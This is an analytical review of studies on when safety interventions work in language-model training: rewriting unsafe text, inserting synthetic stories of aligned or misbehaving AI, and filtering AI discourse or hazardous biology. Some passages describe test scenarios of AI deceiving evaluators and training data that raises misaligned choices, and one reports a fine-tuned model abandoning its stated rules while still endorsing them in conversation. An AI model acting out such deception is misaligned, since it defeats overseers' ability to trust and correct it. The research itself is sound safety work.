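To measure safety, the team had each model continue prompts from five test sets: held-out unsafe passages from RedPajama, two collections of prompts that tend to draw out toxic or hateful text, and the safe and unsafe halves of XSTest, a set of questions for testing whether models refuse too readily. The team used GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to classify each continuation as safe or unsafe by a vote over several runs. The safety score is the weighted average, across the five sets, of the percentage of continuations classified as safe. The grader is a different model from the training judge, which makes the test less circular than the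 one in the 2023 study, although the grader received the same instructions as the training judge.

| Method | Arm | Control's score | Score with the method | Gain in points | Unsafe outputs removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrites only | From scratch | 85.2 | 96.7 | 11.5 | 78% |
| Rewrites only | Continued | 75.5 | 86.5 | 11.0 | 45% |
| Rollout or rewrite, as judged | From scratch | 85.2 | 97.5 | 12.3 | 83% |
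| Rollout or rewrite, as judged | Continued | 75.5 | 85.0 | 9.5 | 39% |

Rewriting unsafe passages gained 11.5 points in training from scratch and 11.0 points in continued training, so continued training reproduced 96% of the gain (11.0 / 11.5). A researcher who only wanted to measure the gain in points could have skipped the from-scratch run.

Proportionally, the two reductions are very different. The rate of unsafe outputs fell from 14.8% to 3.3% with training from scratch, a 78% reduction, and from 24.5% to 13.5% with continued training, a 45% reduction. The continued model still produced about four times as many unsafe outputs as the one trained from scratch.

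As in the invented insult example, the disagreement comes from the controls. The continued control was unsafe 1.66 times as often as the from-scratch control, which almost offsets the smaller proportional reduction: (45% / 78%) × 1.66 is about 96%. If the continued control had scored 80 rather than 75.5, the same 45% reduction would have given a share of only 78%.

Tan and colleagues suggested that their approach might bring much larger improvements if it started earlier in pretraining. Some columns of the table show this, but others do not.

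Continued training looks worse on both measures with the judged recipe. It reproduced 77% of the from-scratch effect and removed 39% of unsafe outputs, compared with 83% from scratch. The ranking of the two recipes also reversed. Compared with plain rewrites, the judged recipe scored 0.8 points higher on safety from scratch but 1.5 points lower in continued training, so a team that chose its recipe from the continued runs would have picked plain rewrites.

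These gaps between recipes are too small to support strong conclusions. A later table in the same work lists 92.7 for what appears to be a model that scored 91.1 in the main results, a difference as large as the gaps. The recipes differ far more in the quality of the text they produce, and the team would have drawn badly wrong conclusions about that quality from the continued runs.

### Why nonsense scores as safe

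GPT-OSS-120B judged quality by comparing each model's continuations with those of the original Llama checkpoint, which scores 50% by definition. The from-scratch control won 1.3% of these comparisons on ordinary prefixes and 2.4% on unsafe ones. The from-scratch model trained on rewrites won 1.6% and 2.4%. All the continued-training models in the table above scored between 49% and 55%.

A model can score high on safety while producing incoherent text. In the continued arm, Tan and colleagues trained a model on its own single rollouts, with no judge to reject the bad ones. The model collapsed and produced meaningless sequences of words or symbols. It won 2.0% of quality comparisons on ordinary prefixes, but its safety score was 99.5, the highest of any model in the main comparisons.

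This happens because the grader is instructed to judge only whether a piece of text is safe. The text doesn't have to make sense or respond to the prompt, so a string of random symbols passes easily.

The from-scratch control won even fewer comparisons on ordinary prefixes than the collapsed model. This doesn't mean that its output was all gibberish, because a clumsy but readable continuation would also lose to Llama's nearly every time. But the most likely explanation for its safety score is that it often failed to write anything coherent enough to be offensive. It had trained only on continuations of obscene documents, for 21,000 steps at a high learning rate, yet it scored almost ten points safer than a Llama model trained on the same material for 2,000 steps at a lower learning rate.

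An automated grader can also err in the opposite direction. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned chat models on tasks with one-word or one-letter answers and then asked them harmful questions. Some models replied with a single character. Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, labelled many of these replies unsafe, and for one of the models, the average harmfulness rate it reported rose as the text became less coherent. The graders may differ because Llama Guard saw the harmful question together with the reply, whereas the grader at Meta saw only the continuation. Because the direction of the error varies, no standard correction for incoherence will work across studies. Researchers have to check the direction for each grader, and here the collapsed run provides that check.

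### How much nonsense could distort the comparison

Suppose a fraction g of a model's outputs is nonsense that always passes, and the remaining outputs are unsafe at a rate u. The measured rate of unsafe outputs is then (1 − g)u. If the control and the treated model produce nonsense equally often, the factor cancels out of the proportional reduction:

1 − (1 − g)u_treated / (1 − g)u_control = 1 − u_treated / u_control

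The gain in points still shrinks by the factor 1 − g, so this kind of contamination makes a from-scratch effect look smaller in points than it is. Continued training then appears to reproduce more of the effect than it does.

The distortion could be large. If a coherent from-scratch control would have been unsafe as often as the continued one, 24.5% of the time, then the measured rate of 14.8% implies that about 40% of the from-scratch control's outputs were nonsense. Without the nonsense, rewriting would have lowered the unsafe rate by 19 points from scratch instead of 11.5, and continued training would have reproduced 58% of the effect instead of 96%. The assumption may well be wrong, but the calculation shows that the agreement could easily be an accident.

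The proportional figures also have a weakness, because the two from-scratch models may have produced nonsense at different rates. If the rewrite-trained model produced more, the 78% figure is too high. This would explain the whole gap between 78% and 45% only if that model produced coherent outputs about 60% less often than the control. The two models' quality scores are nearly identical, but both are so close to zero that they might not show such a difference.

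It is also unclear what the rewrite-trained model had learned. A barely trained model mostly reproduces the common words and phrases of its training text, so after training on cleaned-up suffixes it would swear less even if it had learned nothing about how to respond to an unsafe prefix.

The judged recipe provides better evidence. The model trained on it from scratch won 32.4% of quality comparisons on ordinary prefixes and 12.1% on unsafe ones, so its text was much better than the control's and presumably contained less nonsense. That should have made a high safety score harder to get, but the model still scored 97.5, so the 83% reduction, if anything, understates the recipe's effect. Continued training achieved a 39% reduction, and nothing suggests that incoherence affected that figure much. For this recipe, it seems fairly safe to conclude that continued training produced a much smaller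 proportional reduction than training from scratch, although the smaller dose and lower learning rate could be enough to explain the difference.

The judge's largest benefit appeared only in training from scratch, where adding it to the rewrites raised the win rate on ordinary prefixes from 1.6% to 32.4%. In continued training, the win rate fell from 52.7% to 49.0%. A pretrained Llama already writes fluently, so it had little to gain from a judge that rewards coherence.

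A simple remedy would be to screen the outputs for coherence and score safety only on those that pass. This would show whether the 11.5 points remain, and it would require another round of grading but no new training.

### The best continued methods have no from-scratch counterpart

Tan and colleagues' most prominently featured safety result, 91.1, comes from a recipe outside the matched comparison that uses online direct preference optimisation (online DPO). The model writes sixteen rollouts for each prefix, the judge scores them along with the original suffix, and training raises the probability of the best candidate relative to the worst. The from-scratch runs never used this objective or more than one rollout.

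The score depends heavily on the number of rollouts. The same recipe scored 82.5 with one rollout, which is below plain rewriting, and 86.2, 85.2 and 85.4 with two, four and eight. It reached 91.1 only with sixteen. More rollouts also slow training, and the team stopped at sixteen because of the computing power required.

Comparing the paper's headline figures would misleadingly suggest that the late intervention worked better. They give a relative improvement in safety of 18.5% for continued pretraining and 14.4% from scratch, but the 18.5% compares the sixteen-rollout model with the untouched checkpoint, which scored 76.9, while the 14.4% compares the judged one-rollout recipe with a properly trained control. Both are also percentages of the safe outputs, not the unsafe ones. Compared with its own control, the sixteen-rollout model removed 64% of unsafe outputs, less than the 78% that plain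 rewriting removed from scratch.

Results also varied widely between the tests that make up the average. On held-out RedPajama passages, which resemble the training text, the sixteen-rollout model's score rose from the control's 67.4 to 93.4. On the unsafe half of XSTest, which asks direct questions, it rose from 35.0 to 49.0, so about half of the answers were still unsafe. The model had learned to steer away from the kind of text it trained on, but this carried over only partly to questions.

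In a more recent version of the method, the model also learns to write a short safety verdict after each passage, imitating the judge's reasoning. Its score rose to 94.6 even when it wrote only one continuation, and to 98.2 when it wrote eight and kept the one its own verdicts rated highest. This version also started from the pretrained Llama checkpoint, and its text still beat Llama's in 71% of quality comparisons on ordinary prefixes.

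A pretrained model can evidently unlearn more than it did through rewriting, which bears on the question of unlearning that Korbak and colleagues raised. Rewriting reached 86.5 in continued training, and a stronger training signal took the same checkpoint to 94.6. How far the stronger signal would take a model trained from scratch is unknown.

### Continued training on cleaner text

Tan and colleagues also continued training Llama on SlimPajama with the ordinary objective and no rewriting, as a baseline for training on safe, high-quality text. SlimPajama is derived from RedPajama, and they describe it as more aggressively filtered for safety and quality. The safety score was essentially unchanged, going from 76.9 to 77.0.

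This result does not prove that late filtering has no effect, because SlimPajama is a poor test of safety filtering. The chip designer Cerebras made the dataset and lists the cleaning steps in its announcement, *SlimPajama* (2023). Cerebras removed documents with fewer than 200 characters, 1.86% of the total, and then removed duplicates, which cut the data by about half. The announcement mentions no filter for toxic or unsafe content, so an insult that appeared once in a document of normal length would have survived.

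Among the continued runs, further training on the original unsafe suffixes gave 75.5, on SlimPajama 77.0, and on rewritten suffixes 86.5. Replacing obscene documents with ordinary ones therefore added only 1.5 points, compared with 11 for rewriting the suffixes to turn away from the obscene content. If the runs shared the same settings, the low learning rate can't fully explain SlimPajama's small effect, because training on rewritten suffixes had a much larger effect at the same rate.

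This fits the earlier point that filtering late in training gives a model no direct signal to stop behaviors it has already learned. Rewriting provides that signal because it trains the model to respond to unsafe prefixes.

Clean data may have a similar limitation in training from scratch. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue that models can pick up unsafe behaviour even from text that looks harmless. They pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on educational web text with short safety reflections inserted between sentences, which made later attacks on the models much less successful. In separate tests on medical safety, the reflections kept models from acting on unsafe behaviours better than either filtering or rewriting did. This gives some reason to doubt that a true safety filter would have made the SlimPajama run succeed. But Tan and colleagues trained no model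 on SlimPajama from scratch, so their study can't show how much of a filter's effect is lost by starting late.

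## Adding documents about well-behaved and misbehaving AI systems

In their main experiments, Tice and colleagues added documents to the training text without removing or rewriting any of it. Each added document is about an AI system that faces a choice and either behaves well or misbehaves. Some models trained on these documents from the beginning of training and others only near the end.

The team concluded that developers can leave this intervention until late in training. Their results support this for only one of the two late schedules, and only with documents about good behaviour. With documents about bad behaviour, the post-trained model scored above the control in one arm and below it in the other.

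### Why stories about AI might matter

Web text contains a lot about AI, from films about murderous computers to technical papers on how a system might deceive its developers. If a prompt begins "You are an artificial intelligence", a base model may continue it as though the AI were like those in the films. Tice and colleagues call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that goes against what the developers wanted. They call the mix of good and bad behaviour that a base model draws on when playing a given role the alignment prior.

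The AI Futures Project argues in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* that pretraining has a minor influence on a model's alignment compared with post-training. Its example is Claude 4, which mostly behaves like the helpful assistant Anthropic trained it to be rather than like the Terminator. If that's right, the documents should have a large effect on base models and a small one on post-trained assistants.

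### The questions and the documents

Claude Opus 4.5, a model from Anthropic, wrote 4,174 test questions based on passages about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers an aligned action and a misaligned one that has some practical appeal. In one question, an AI is designing its successor. It can either give the successor the goals its developers specified, even if the AI's own preferences disappear, or make the successor loyal to the AI's values and have it look compliant to evaluators.

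Of these questions, 2,671 come from articles, essays and podcast transcripts, and 1,503 come from a textbook. The added documents cover only the article questions. For each one, other language models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI takes the aligned action (positive documents) and about as many in which it takes the misaligned one (negative documents). They include news reports, research papers, lecture transcripts and film plots. The models' instructions were to explain why the AI chose as it did and rejected the alternative, without repeating the options word for word. The collection contains nearly 15 million documents and about 11 billion tokens.

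A model trained on all the positive documents gets about 2 million tokens per article question, and even the late schedules provide about 190,000, the length of a long novel. With that much text, the documents come close to teaching the answers, so the textbook questions are a better test of whether a model has learned anything more general.

The team asked each question in four wordings, each with the two options in both orders, and averaged the results across these eight formats. A model that guesses at random would choose the misaligned option half the time.

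### Three schedules

All the models had 500 billion tokens of pretraining and 50 billion of midtraining. They differed in when the documents appeared.

| Schedule | Ordinary tokens first | Synthetic tokens | Documents' share of the text while they appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 0 | 5.5 billion | about 1% |
| Midtraining only | 500 billion | 0.5 billion | about 1% |
| Continued training | 550 billion | 0.5 billion | 50% |

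The continued run lasted one billion tokens, half from new documents and half replayed from midtraining. That is about 0.2% of the 551 billion total, though Tice and colleagues call it the final 1% of training. At their batch size, the run updated the weights only about 240 times.

The learning rate, at least, doesn't put the continued arm at much of a disadvantage. At the start of the run it rose again to 0.000225, three-quarters of the pretraining peak. The gap was much larger in Tan and colleagues' study.

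The "throughout" and "midtraining only" schedules also make a fairly clean comparison. Both use the same synthetic documents in midtraining, so they differ mainly in whether the model was trained on another 5 billion tokens of documents before midtraining.

### Late documents moved base models more

The best-known results come from the models trained on the documents throughout. Positive documents lowered misaligned choices on the article questions from 45% to 9%, and negative documents raised them to 51%. Schedules that added the documents late had even larger effects.

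| Documents | Schedule | Article questions | Textbook questions | Share reproduced, article questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Control | 44.7% | 39.6% | |
| Positive | Throughout | 9.2% | 5.9% | |
| Positive | Midtraining only | 6.0% | 4.3% | 109% |
| Positive | Continued training | 0.9% | 0.6% | 123% |
| Negative | Throughout | 50.8% | 40.1% | |
| Negative | Midtraining only | 67.2% | 59.8% | 369% |
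| Negative | Continued training | 73.5% | 67.9% | 472% |

For positive documents, the shares are only a little over 100% because training from scratch had already removed most of the misaligned choices. The remaining rates differ much more, with the from-scratch model choosing the misaligned option ten times as often as the continued one.

For negative documents, the shares are very large mainly because the from-scratch effect is so small. On the textbook questions, that effect is half a percentage point, less than the variation between prompt formats, so a share would be meaningless.

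Guessing would also produce a figure of about 51%. The control's 45% is close to guessing too, and the control was the base model most prone to favouring an option because of its position. Its score may therefore reflect the lack of a clear preference more than bad behaviour. The from-scratch model still had no clear preference for the misaligned option after 5.5 billion tokens about misbehaving AI, but half a billion tokens at the end of training produced a clear preference for it.

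Having more documents earlier seems to have weakened the effect. The positive model with documents throughout did slightly worse than the one with documents only in midtraining, and the negative model changed much less. This can't be explained only by recent text tending to have more influence than older text, since both models had the same documents in midtraining. Tice and colleagues also couldn't explain why the misalignment rate of the negative "throughout" model dropped substantially within the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, although the proportion of negative documents hadn't changed.

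### Post-training changed the order

All the models then went through the same post-training, which consisted of two passes over 2.15 million conversations (about 4 billion tokens) and then training on about 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The matching control is the unfiltered model after this post-training. It chose the misaligned option on 34.9% of article questions when the prompt contained only the question and instructions for answering.

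| Positive documents | Misaligned choices | Reduction in points | Proportional reduction | Share reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 34.9% | | | |
| Throughout | 13.2% | 21.7 | 62% | |
| Midtraining only | 24.2% | 10.7 | 31% | 49% |
| Continued training | 15.2% | 19.7 | 56% | 91% |

The continued run reproduced 91% of the from-scratch effect with one-eleventh of the documents. The remaining gap of two points is about as large as the uncertainty from prompt wording. The team also tested three system prompts (instructions placed before the question, such as "You are a helpful AI assistant"), and with those the continued run reproduced between 93% and 100% of the effect. On the textbook questions it reproduced slightly less, between 85% and 93% across all four prompts.

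Inserting documents only in midtraining worked less well. Tice and colleagues say that midtraining alone captures the majority of the benefit, and it did in the base models. After post-training, the share it captured was 69% to 81% with a system prompt. Without one, the share was just under half overall and 39% on the textbook questions.

The two late schedules had the same number of synthetic tokens, so the amount of synthetic data can't explain why continued training did better. In the continued run, the documents were far more concentrated and also came later. The experiment doesn't show which of these differences mattered.

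Post-training also weakened the effects of late insertion more quickly. With the prompt "You are an AI assistant", the closest match to the wording used with base models, the rate rose from 9.2% to 12.4% for the "throughout" model, from 6.0% to 20.2% for midtraining only, and from 0.9% to 14.4% for continued training. A researcher who tested only base models would have concluded that late insertion is much better.

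Tice and colleagues attribute the increases to a mismatch between their documents, which are about deception and loss of control, and the safety examples in post-training, which are mostly about users with harmful requests. This may explain why post-training didn't help these models, but not why models that were trained on the documents late lost more.

### Negative documents had opposite effects

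After post-training, the model that had negative documents throughout chose the misaligned option 26.9% of the time, eight percentage points less than the control. The rate was 44.6% with negative documents only in midtraining and 45.7% with continued training, both about ten points more than the control. Each difference from the control had the same sign under every system prompt and on the textbook questions.

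Continued training reproduced −135% of the from-scratch effect, so the short run predicted the wrong direction. Tice and colleagues posted a first version of the study on the Alignment Forum for comment, and it shows how this could mislead. That version had only one model trained on documents about misbehaving AI, which were added during midtraining. After post-training, the model was misaligned 60% of the time, compared with 46% for its control, and the team concluded that the effect of negative pretraining partly survives post-training. The later from-scratch run gave the opposite result.

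The team suggest that a model trained early on examples of bad behaviour may learn to recognise it more clearly, which would make the behaviour easier to suppress in post-training. Earlier work on toxic text is consistent with this. The explanation is a reasonable guess, but it rests on one from-scratch run, and the agreement between prompts adds little evidence because every prompt tests the same model.

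Another reason for caution is that the post-trained rate fell both when the team removed text about AI from the training data (to 30.8%) and when they added stories about AI misbehaving. A simple version of the hypothesis would not predict both. An unusually high control score could produce this pattern, and the team had only one unfiltered control.

### Effects on general ability

Tice and colleagues also gave the post-trained models seven standard tests of ability. The main differences for positive documents appear on four of them: MMLU (academic subjects), ARC Easy (school science), PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) and GSM8K (math word problems).

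| Positive documents | MMLU | ARC Easy | PIQA | GSM8K | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 53% | 85% | 66% | 35% | 49% |
| Throughout | 51% | 74% | 55% | 30% | 45% |
| Midtraining only | 47% | 83% | 58% | 37% | 47% |
| Continued training | 47% | 83% | 63% | 36% | 47% |

The average loss is two to four points, which the team describe as minor. But the "throughout" model fell from 66% to 55% on PIQA, where guessing scores 50% because each question has two options. It therefore lost more than two-thirds of the control's score above chance. The late models lost more than the "throughout" model on MMLU and much less on ARC Easy, so their results would have poorly predicted which of its abilities suffer.

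These differences may not come from the documents. The team trained another model with the same positive documents throughout, but on text without other discussion of AI. It scored 66% on PIQA and 84% on ARC Easy, almost the same as the control, but only 24% on GSM8K. If scores can differ by ten points between runs for no obvious reason, the misalignment rates could probably differ by several points too.

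### How firm is the 91%?

Each condition had one run, and the error bars cover only differences in prompt wording. Tice and colleagues took the control's pretraining checkpoint from O'Brien and colleagues instead of training a new one, while the from-scratch models with added documents used a new data order. The control is therefore a better match for the late models, which started from the same checkpoint, than for the from-scratch models. If a second unfiltered run had scored 30% after post-training, the from-scratch reduction would be 16.8 points and the continued share would rise to 117%.

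For the continued arm, the team list no control trained on another billion tokens of ordinary text. If the extra training alone lowered the rate by three points, the share would fall from 91% to 77%.

The extra training can't account for the whole effect, though. The positive and negative continued runs had the same length, learning rate and amount of replay, but after post-training they still differed by 30.5 points, compared with 13.7 points for the two from-scratch models. By this measure, which needs no control, continued training more than doubled the effect of the documents' content.

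The models trained on text without other discussion of AI provide a rough second trial. They received the same positive documents on the same three schedules, and their control is the filtered model without added documents. Continued training reproduced 124% of the from-scratch effect without a system prompt, but 75% to 81% with one. Midtraining alone reproduced 66% to 74%, and it had the highest misalignment rate of the three schedules under every prompt, as in the first set.

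Together, the two sets suggest that a short, concentrated run at the end reproduces most of the effect of positive documents on these questions, perhaps three-quarters or more, but they don't support a figure as precise as 91%. The midtraining schedule was weak in both sets, so its weakness is less likely to be due to chance.

### Beyond two-choice questions

The models did well on the textbook questions even though those had no matching documents, which shows that the models learned more than a list of answers. But a single model wrote both sets of questions, in the same format and about similar dangers. The team had also included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions in midtraining to prepare the models for this format.

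The effect depends heavily on how closely the documents resemble the test. Tice and colleagues tried two collections of fiction in midtraining. One, which added kind and steadfast AI companions to old novels, had about 880 million tokens, more than the late doses of the main documents, but worked much less well. They suggest that the main documents may have worked because they were so similar to the test questions.

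The documents also did not protect models from emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow data, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly in general. The model with positive documents throughout was as vulnerable as the others.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tests the same documents on a stronger model. In March 2026, OpenAI researchers trained copies of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, a 2025 reasoning model, on about 340 million tokens of either positive or negative documents. A third copy skipped this stage. The researchers then trained all three to reason, using mathematics, coding and question-answering tasks, but gave them no safety training.

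On the two-choice questions, the models ranked in the expected order, although the gaps were smaller than in the original study. In conversation, however, the positive and negative models scored about the same on most tests, and the negative model did better on a test of concern for people's long-term wellbeing. On tests that let the models act on their own, such as coding tasks that can only be passed by cheating, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

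In conversation, the model trained on either set of documents was at least as well aligned as the baseline. OpenAI suggests that either kind of document may make alignment more salient to the model. The baseline had no extra training, so the improvement could also have come from the additional training itself.

This is a serious limit on what the documents are known to do, but it doesn't show that inserting them late was the cause, because OpenAI trained no from-scratch version. Its researchers note that the effects of earlier insertion might last better through reinforcement learning.

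### How easily later training undoes a late effect

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when post-training contradicts the documents, which it didn't do in the original study. They invented a world in which an AI assigns ships' crews to trading runs. They trained some models on documents about dispatchers following a charter of fairness rules, and others on documents about dispatchers maximising profit. Unlike the original study, theirs included a control trained on an equal amount of ordinary text.

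The main model had about 110 billion parameters and trained on 190 million tokens of documents. The team then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the fair choice of crew was also the profitable one. When fairness and profit later conflicted, the model trained on documents about the charter followed it 90% of the time. When the team changed 164 of the fine-tuning examples (2%) to favour profit where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time, although in conversation it still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before.

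The effect of documents added late in training can therefore look strong until post-training works against it, and asking the model about its values may not reveal the change. Baines and colleagues didn't train any models from scratch either, so documents included from the start of training might have been just as easy to override.

In the first version of their study, Tice and colleagues thought they had evidence that pretraining has a more lasting effect. They had trained the finished assistants further on harmless coding and multiple-choice questions, and the unfiltered model and the one with negative documents returned to their misalignment rates from before post-training. When they repeated the test with more data and a slightly different mix, the effect disappeared. They wrote that they had been "mostly reading tea leaves" and withdrew the claim.

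### The same dose, early or late

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct follow-up on timing, *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, which is a fourth true pair. They wrote a list of values, and a language model used it to write short first-person comments on about 10% of the training documents. One model trained on the comments from the start. Another trained on ordinary text and got the same comments only in midtraining, when the documents were repeated but the model learned only from the comments. The two models therefore learned from the same tokens, unlike the models in the original study, where the early dose was eleven times the late one.

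The larger models had 3 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens. Late comments worked at least as well as early ones for resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers out of a model. On moral dilemmas, however, comments from the start reduced risky choices by about 18 points compared with ordinary training and about 19 points compared with late comments, so adding the comments late gave no reduction.

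Dose can't explain that gap, but the two models did differ in learning rate and in the concentration of the comments. The gap was much smaller, about 4 points, in models with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, so a small trial would have missed most of it. Minder and colleagues also found that the advantage on dilemmas appeared only when the post-training answers came from the same list of values and were written in the same style.

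These dilemmas were also two-choice questions, so the format alone doesn't explain why late training worked in one study and failed in the other. A more likely reason is that the original study's documents describe situations very close to those in its test, whereas none of the comments were about the dilemmas. Late training may be enough to teach a model what an AI does in a particular kind of situation, but not to give it values that it applies in new situations. The slightly lower shares on the textbook questions fit this idea, though they are weak evidence. Both studies had one run per condition, so the difference between their results needs to be replicated.

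### The filter was never tried late

Tice and colleagues also trained a model from scratch on text without most discussion of AI. Their filter deleted any document that mentioned an AI company, a common technical term or a famous fictional AI such as HAL 9000. It also deleted documents that combined a word like "robot" with a word like "kills" or "dangerous". The filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining text, and the team replaced the deleted documents by repeating some of the remaining ones.

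The filtered base model chose the misaligned option on 31% of article questions, compared with 45% for the control. After post-training, the gap shrank to about 4 points without a system prompt and nearly 10 points with the prompt "You are an AI assistant". Because the filter removed neutral and technical writing along with the frightening stories, the result can't show which removal lowered the rate.

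No model in the study went from unfiltered pretraining to filtered midtraining, so the claim that late insertion is enough applies only to added documents. Filtering late seems more likely to fail than adding documents late. Testing this would have cost only about $3,200 at the team's own prices, because the unfiltered checkpoint and the filtered midtraining text already existed and midtraining is an eleventh of the tokens.

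## Filtering out hazardous biology

Neither Tice and colleagues nor O'Brien and colleagues tested late filtering, though O'Brien and colleagues came closest. They trained a suite of 6.9-billion-parameter models to find out whether filtering can keep a model from learning biology that might help someone build a weapon. They varied the strength of the filter separately in pretraining and midtraining, but every filtered model trained on filtered text from the first step. No later study appears to have trained a model with unfiltered pretraining followed by filtered midtraining.

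The released checkpoints still offer rough evidence that a late filter would leave most of the knowledge in that model.

### A word list and a classifier

The filter has two stages. The first checks each document for technical terms that seldom appear in general text. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, extracted these terms from 15,231 scientific papers on sensitive topics, and the final list has 6,178 of them. A document that contains two or more goes on to the second stage, where a small classifier called ModernBERT estimates whether the document is about the sensitive topics or only shares their vocabulary.

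On a test set that included web pages, the word list caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. The word list alone removed 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of midtraining documents. Adding the classifier cut the midtraining removals to 4.96%. O'Brien and colleagues call the word list alone the strong filter, because it removes more, and the word list plus classifier the weak filter. Even with the classifier, filtering added less than 1% to the compute used for training.

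All the models trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining text. Half of the midtraining text was new web pages, 23% was academic papers, and most of the rest was instruction examples and Wikipedia. The team chose this mix partly to raise the unfiltered model's score on the biology test, so that filtering would have room to lower it.

### Two forms of the knowledge test

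The test is WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-option questions about biology that experts consider related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so O'Brien and colleagues gave three other models the answer options without the questions and dropped the 405 questions that all three got right. The remaining 868 make up the multiple-choice form of the test.

The second form, called cloze, never presents the options together. The model receives the question and one answer at a time, and each answer gets a score:

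score(answer) = (1/n) Σ log P(token i | question, earlier answer tokens)

Here n is the number of tokens in the answer, so long answers have no built-in disadvantage. The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. This form has 1,076 questions and is harder because the model can't compare the options and eliminate the odd one out. Guessing would score 25% on either form.

| Pretraining filter | Midtraining filter | Multiple choice | Cloze | Average of four general tests |
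|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42.97% | 36.34% | 56.05% |
| Word list | Word list | 35.37% | 24.44% | 55.53% |
| Word list | Word list and classifier | 33.99% | 26.77% | 57.88% |
| Word list and classifier | Word list and classifier | 35.25% | 25.74% | 57.37% |
| Word list and classifier | Word list | 36.75% | 25.19% | 56.22% |

Filtering both stages with the word list removed 42% of the unfiltered model's above-chance score on multiple-choice questions and all of it on cloze questions. The cloze result is probably the better measure of what the models know, since O'Brien and colleagues suspect that models can learn general tricks for multiple-choice questions. When the team trained an unfiltered and a filtered model on nearly 100,000 multiple-choice examples, both gained about two points and the gap remained, so unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain the lower multiple-choice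 scores.

A much lighter filter had much of the same effect. EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the model card for the released suite, lists a version filtered with a far more lenient classifier threshold. This filter removed only 0.94% of pretraining documents and 2.02% of midtraining documents, but the cloze score still fell to 29.37%, 61% of the way to chance. Most of the unfiltered model's above-chance performance on these questions evidently came from a very small part of its training text.

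### What the table leaves out

Changing the filter in either stage moved the scores by less than three points. With this many questions, sampling error alone is about 1.6 points on multiple choice and 1.3 on cloze, and the team trained only one model per combination of filters. Models with the stricter midtraining filter scored slightly higher on multiple choice and slightly lower on cloze, a difference that is most likely noise.

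All four filtered models reached midtraining with little knowledge of hazardous biology, so a stricter midtraining filter could only withhold a little more. The comparison therefore tests the strictness of the midtraining filter, not whether such a filter helps a model that has already learned the material. It does not show that the midtraining filter hardly matters, or that it would be enough on its own.

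The model card includes scores from before midtraining, which make the gap easy to locate. Each cell below shows the multiple-choice score, then the cloze score.

| Pretraining text | After pretraining | Midtraining text | After midtraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.3%, 36.1% | Unfiltered | 43.0%, 36.3% |
| Unfiltered | 38.3%, 36.1% | Filtered | never trained |
| Filtered by word list | 33.3%, 25.7% | Filtered by word list | 35.4%, 24.4% |
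| Filtered by both stages | 33.5%, 24.7% | Filtered by both stages | 35.3%, 25.7% |

Anyone with the hardware could train the model missing from the second row. EleutherAI, the research group that led the project, has released the unfiltered checkpoint from the end of pretraining, and the code for the filter is public. Training the model would require only the midtraining stage, or about 1,400 GPU-hours. The ordinary unfiltered model can serve as the control, because it is the same checkpoint after the same amount of unfiltered midtraining.

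That control matters because the unfiltered model's score on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, fell from 63% to 47% during midtraining without a filter. A researcher who compared the missing model with the untouched checkpoint would probably find a similar drop and might blame the filter.

### A forecast for the missing model

The unfiltered model's score on cloze questions barely changed during midtraining, rising from 36.1% to 36.3%. Filtering only the midtraining data would therefore have prevented almost no new learning, so it could lower the score only by making the model forget what it had learned in pretraining.

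Filtered midtraining changed the cloze score by an average of 0.4 points across the four filtered models. If it erased nothing from the unfiltered checkpoint and otherwise affected it in the same way, the missing model would score about 36.4%, the same as its control. Continued training would then reproduce none of the 11.9-point effect that the word list had in training from scratch.

The multiple-choice forecast is a little higher. Filtered midtraining raised those scores by 1.9 points on average, which would take the unfiltered checkpoint from 38.3% to about 40.2%. Its control scored 43.0%, so the late filter would lower the score by 2.8 points, or 37% of the 7.6-point effect of filtering from scratch. The sampling errors are large enough that the true share could easily be zero or more than half. Even if 37% is right, it would mean that the control had gained from the science-heavy midtraining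 text and the filtered model hadn't, not that the filtered model had lost any knowledge.

Another forecast can be based on how much of the sensitive text a late filter would catch. The word list flagged about 34.5 million documents in pretraining and 8.3 million in midtraining, so filtering midtraining alone would remove about a fifth of the flagged documents. Midtraining documents were shorter on average, so the fraction may be closer to a tenth when measured in tokens.

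Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, studied what happens when a model trains on only a fraction f of the examples of a skill. They worked with odds, meaning the probability of a right answer divided by the probability of a wrong one. They compared models that were equally good at predicting the rest of the text and found that

odds(f) = f × odds(1) + (1 − f) × odds(0)

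where odds(1) belongs to a model trained on all the examples and odds(0) to one trained on none. Rearranging gives

odds(1) − odds(f) = (1 − f) × [odds(1) − odds(0)]

The bracket on the right is the effect of complete filtering from scratch, so the share of that effect reproduced, measured in odds, is the fraction of examples removed. For a late filter on the biology suite, that share would be between a tenth and a fifth.

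Without being fitted to the data, the formula was accurate for responses to check in chess and, in a 7-billion-parameter language model, for the capitals of countries. For several other skills, it was inaccurate by a wide margin unless Marosi and Antal fitted it. They also removed examples evenly throughout training. Recent text often has more influence than old text, so a filter applied only to the last fifth of training might do better than the formula predicts, though it would have to do far better to resemble filtering from scratch.

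### Why removing text late differs from adding it

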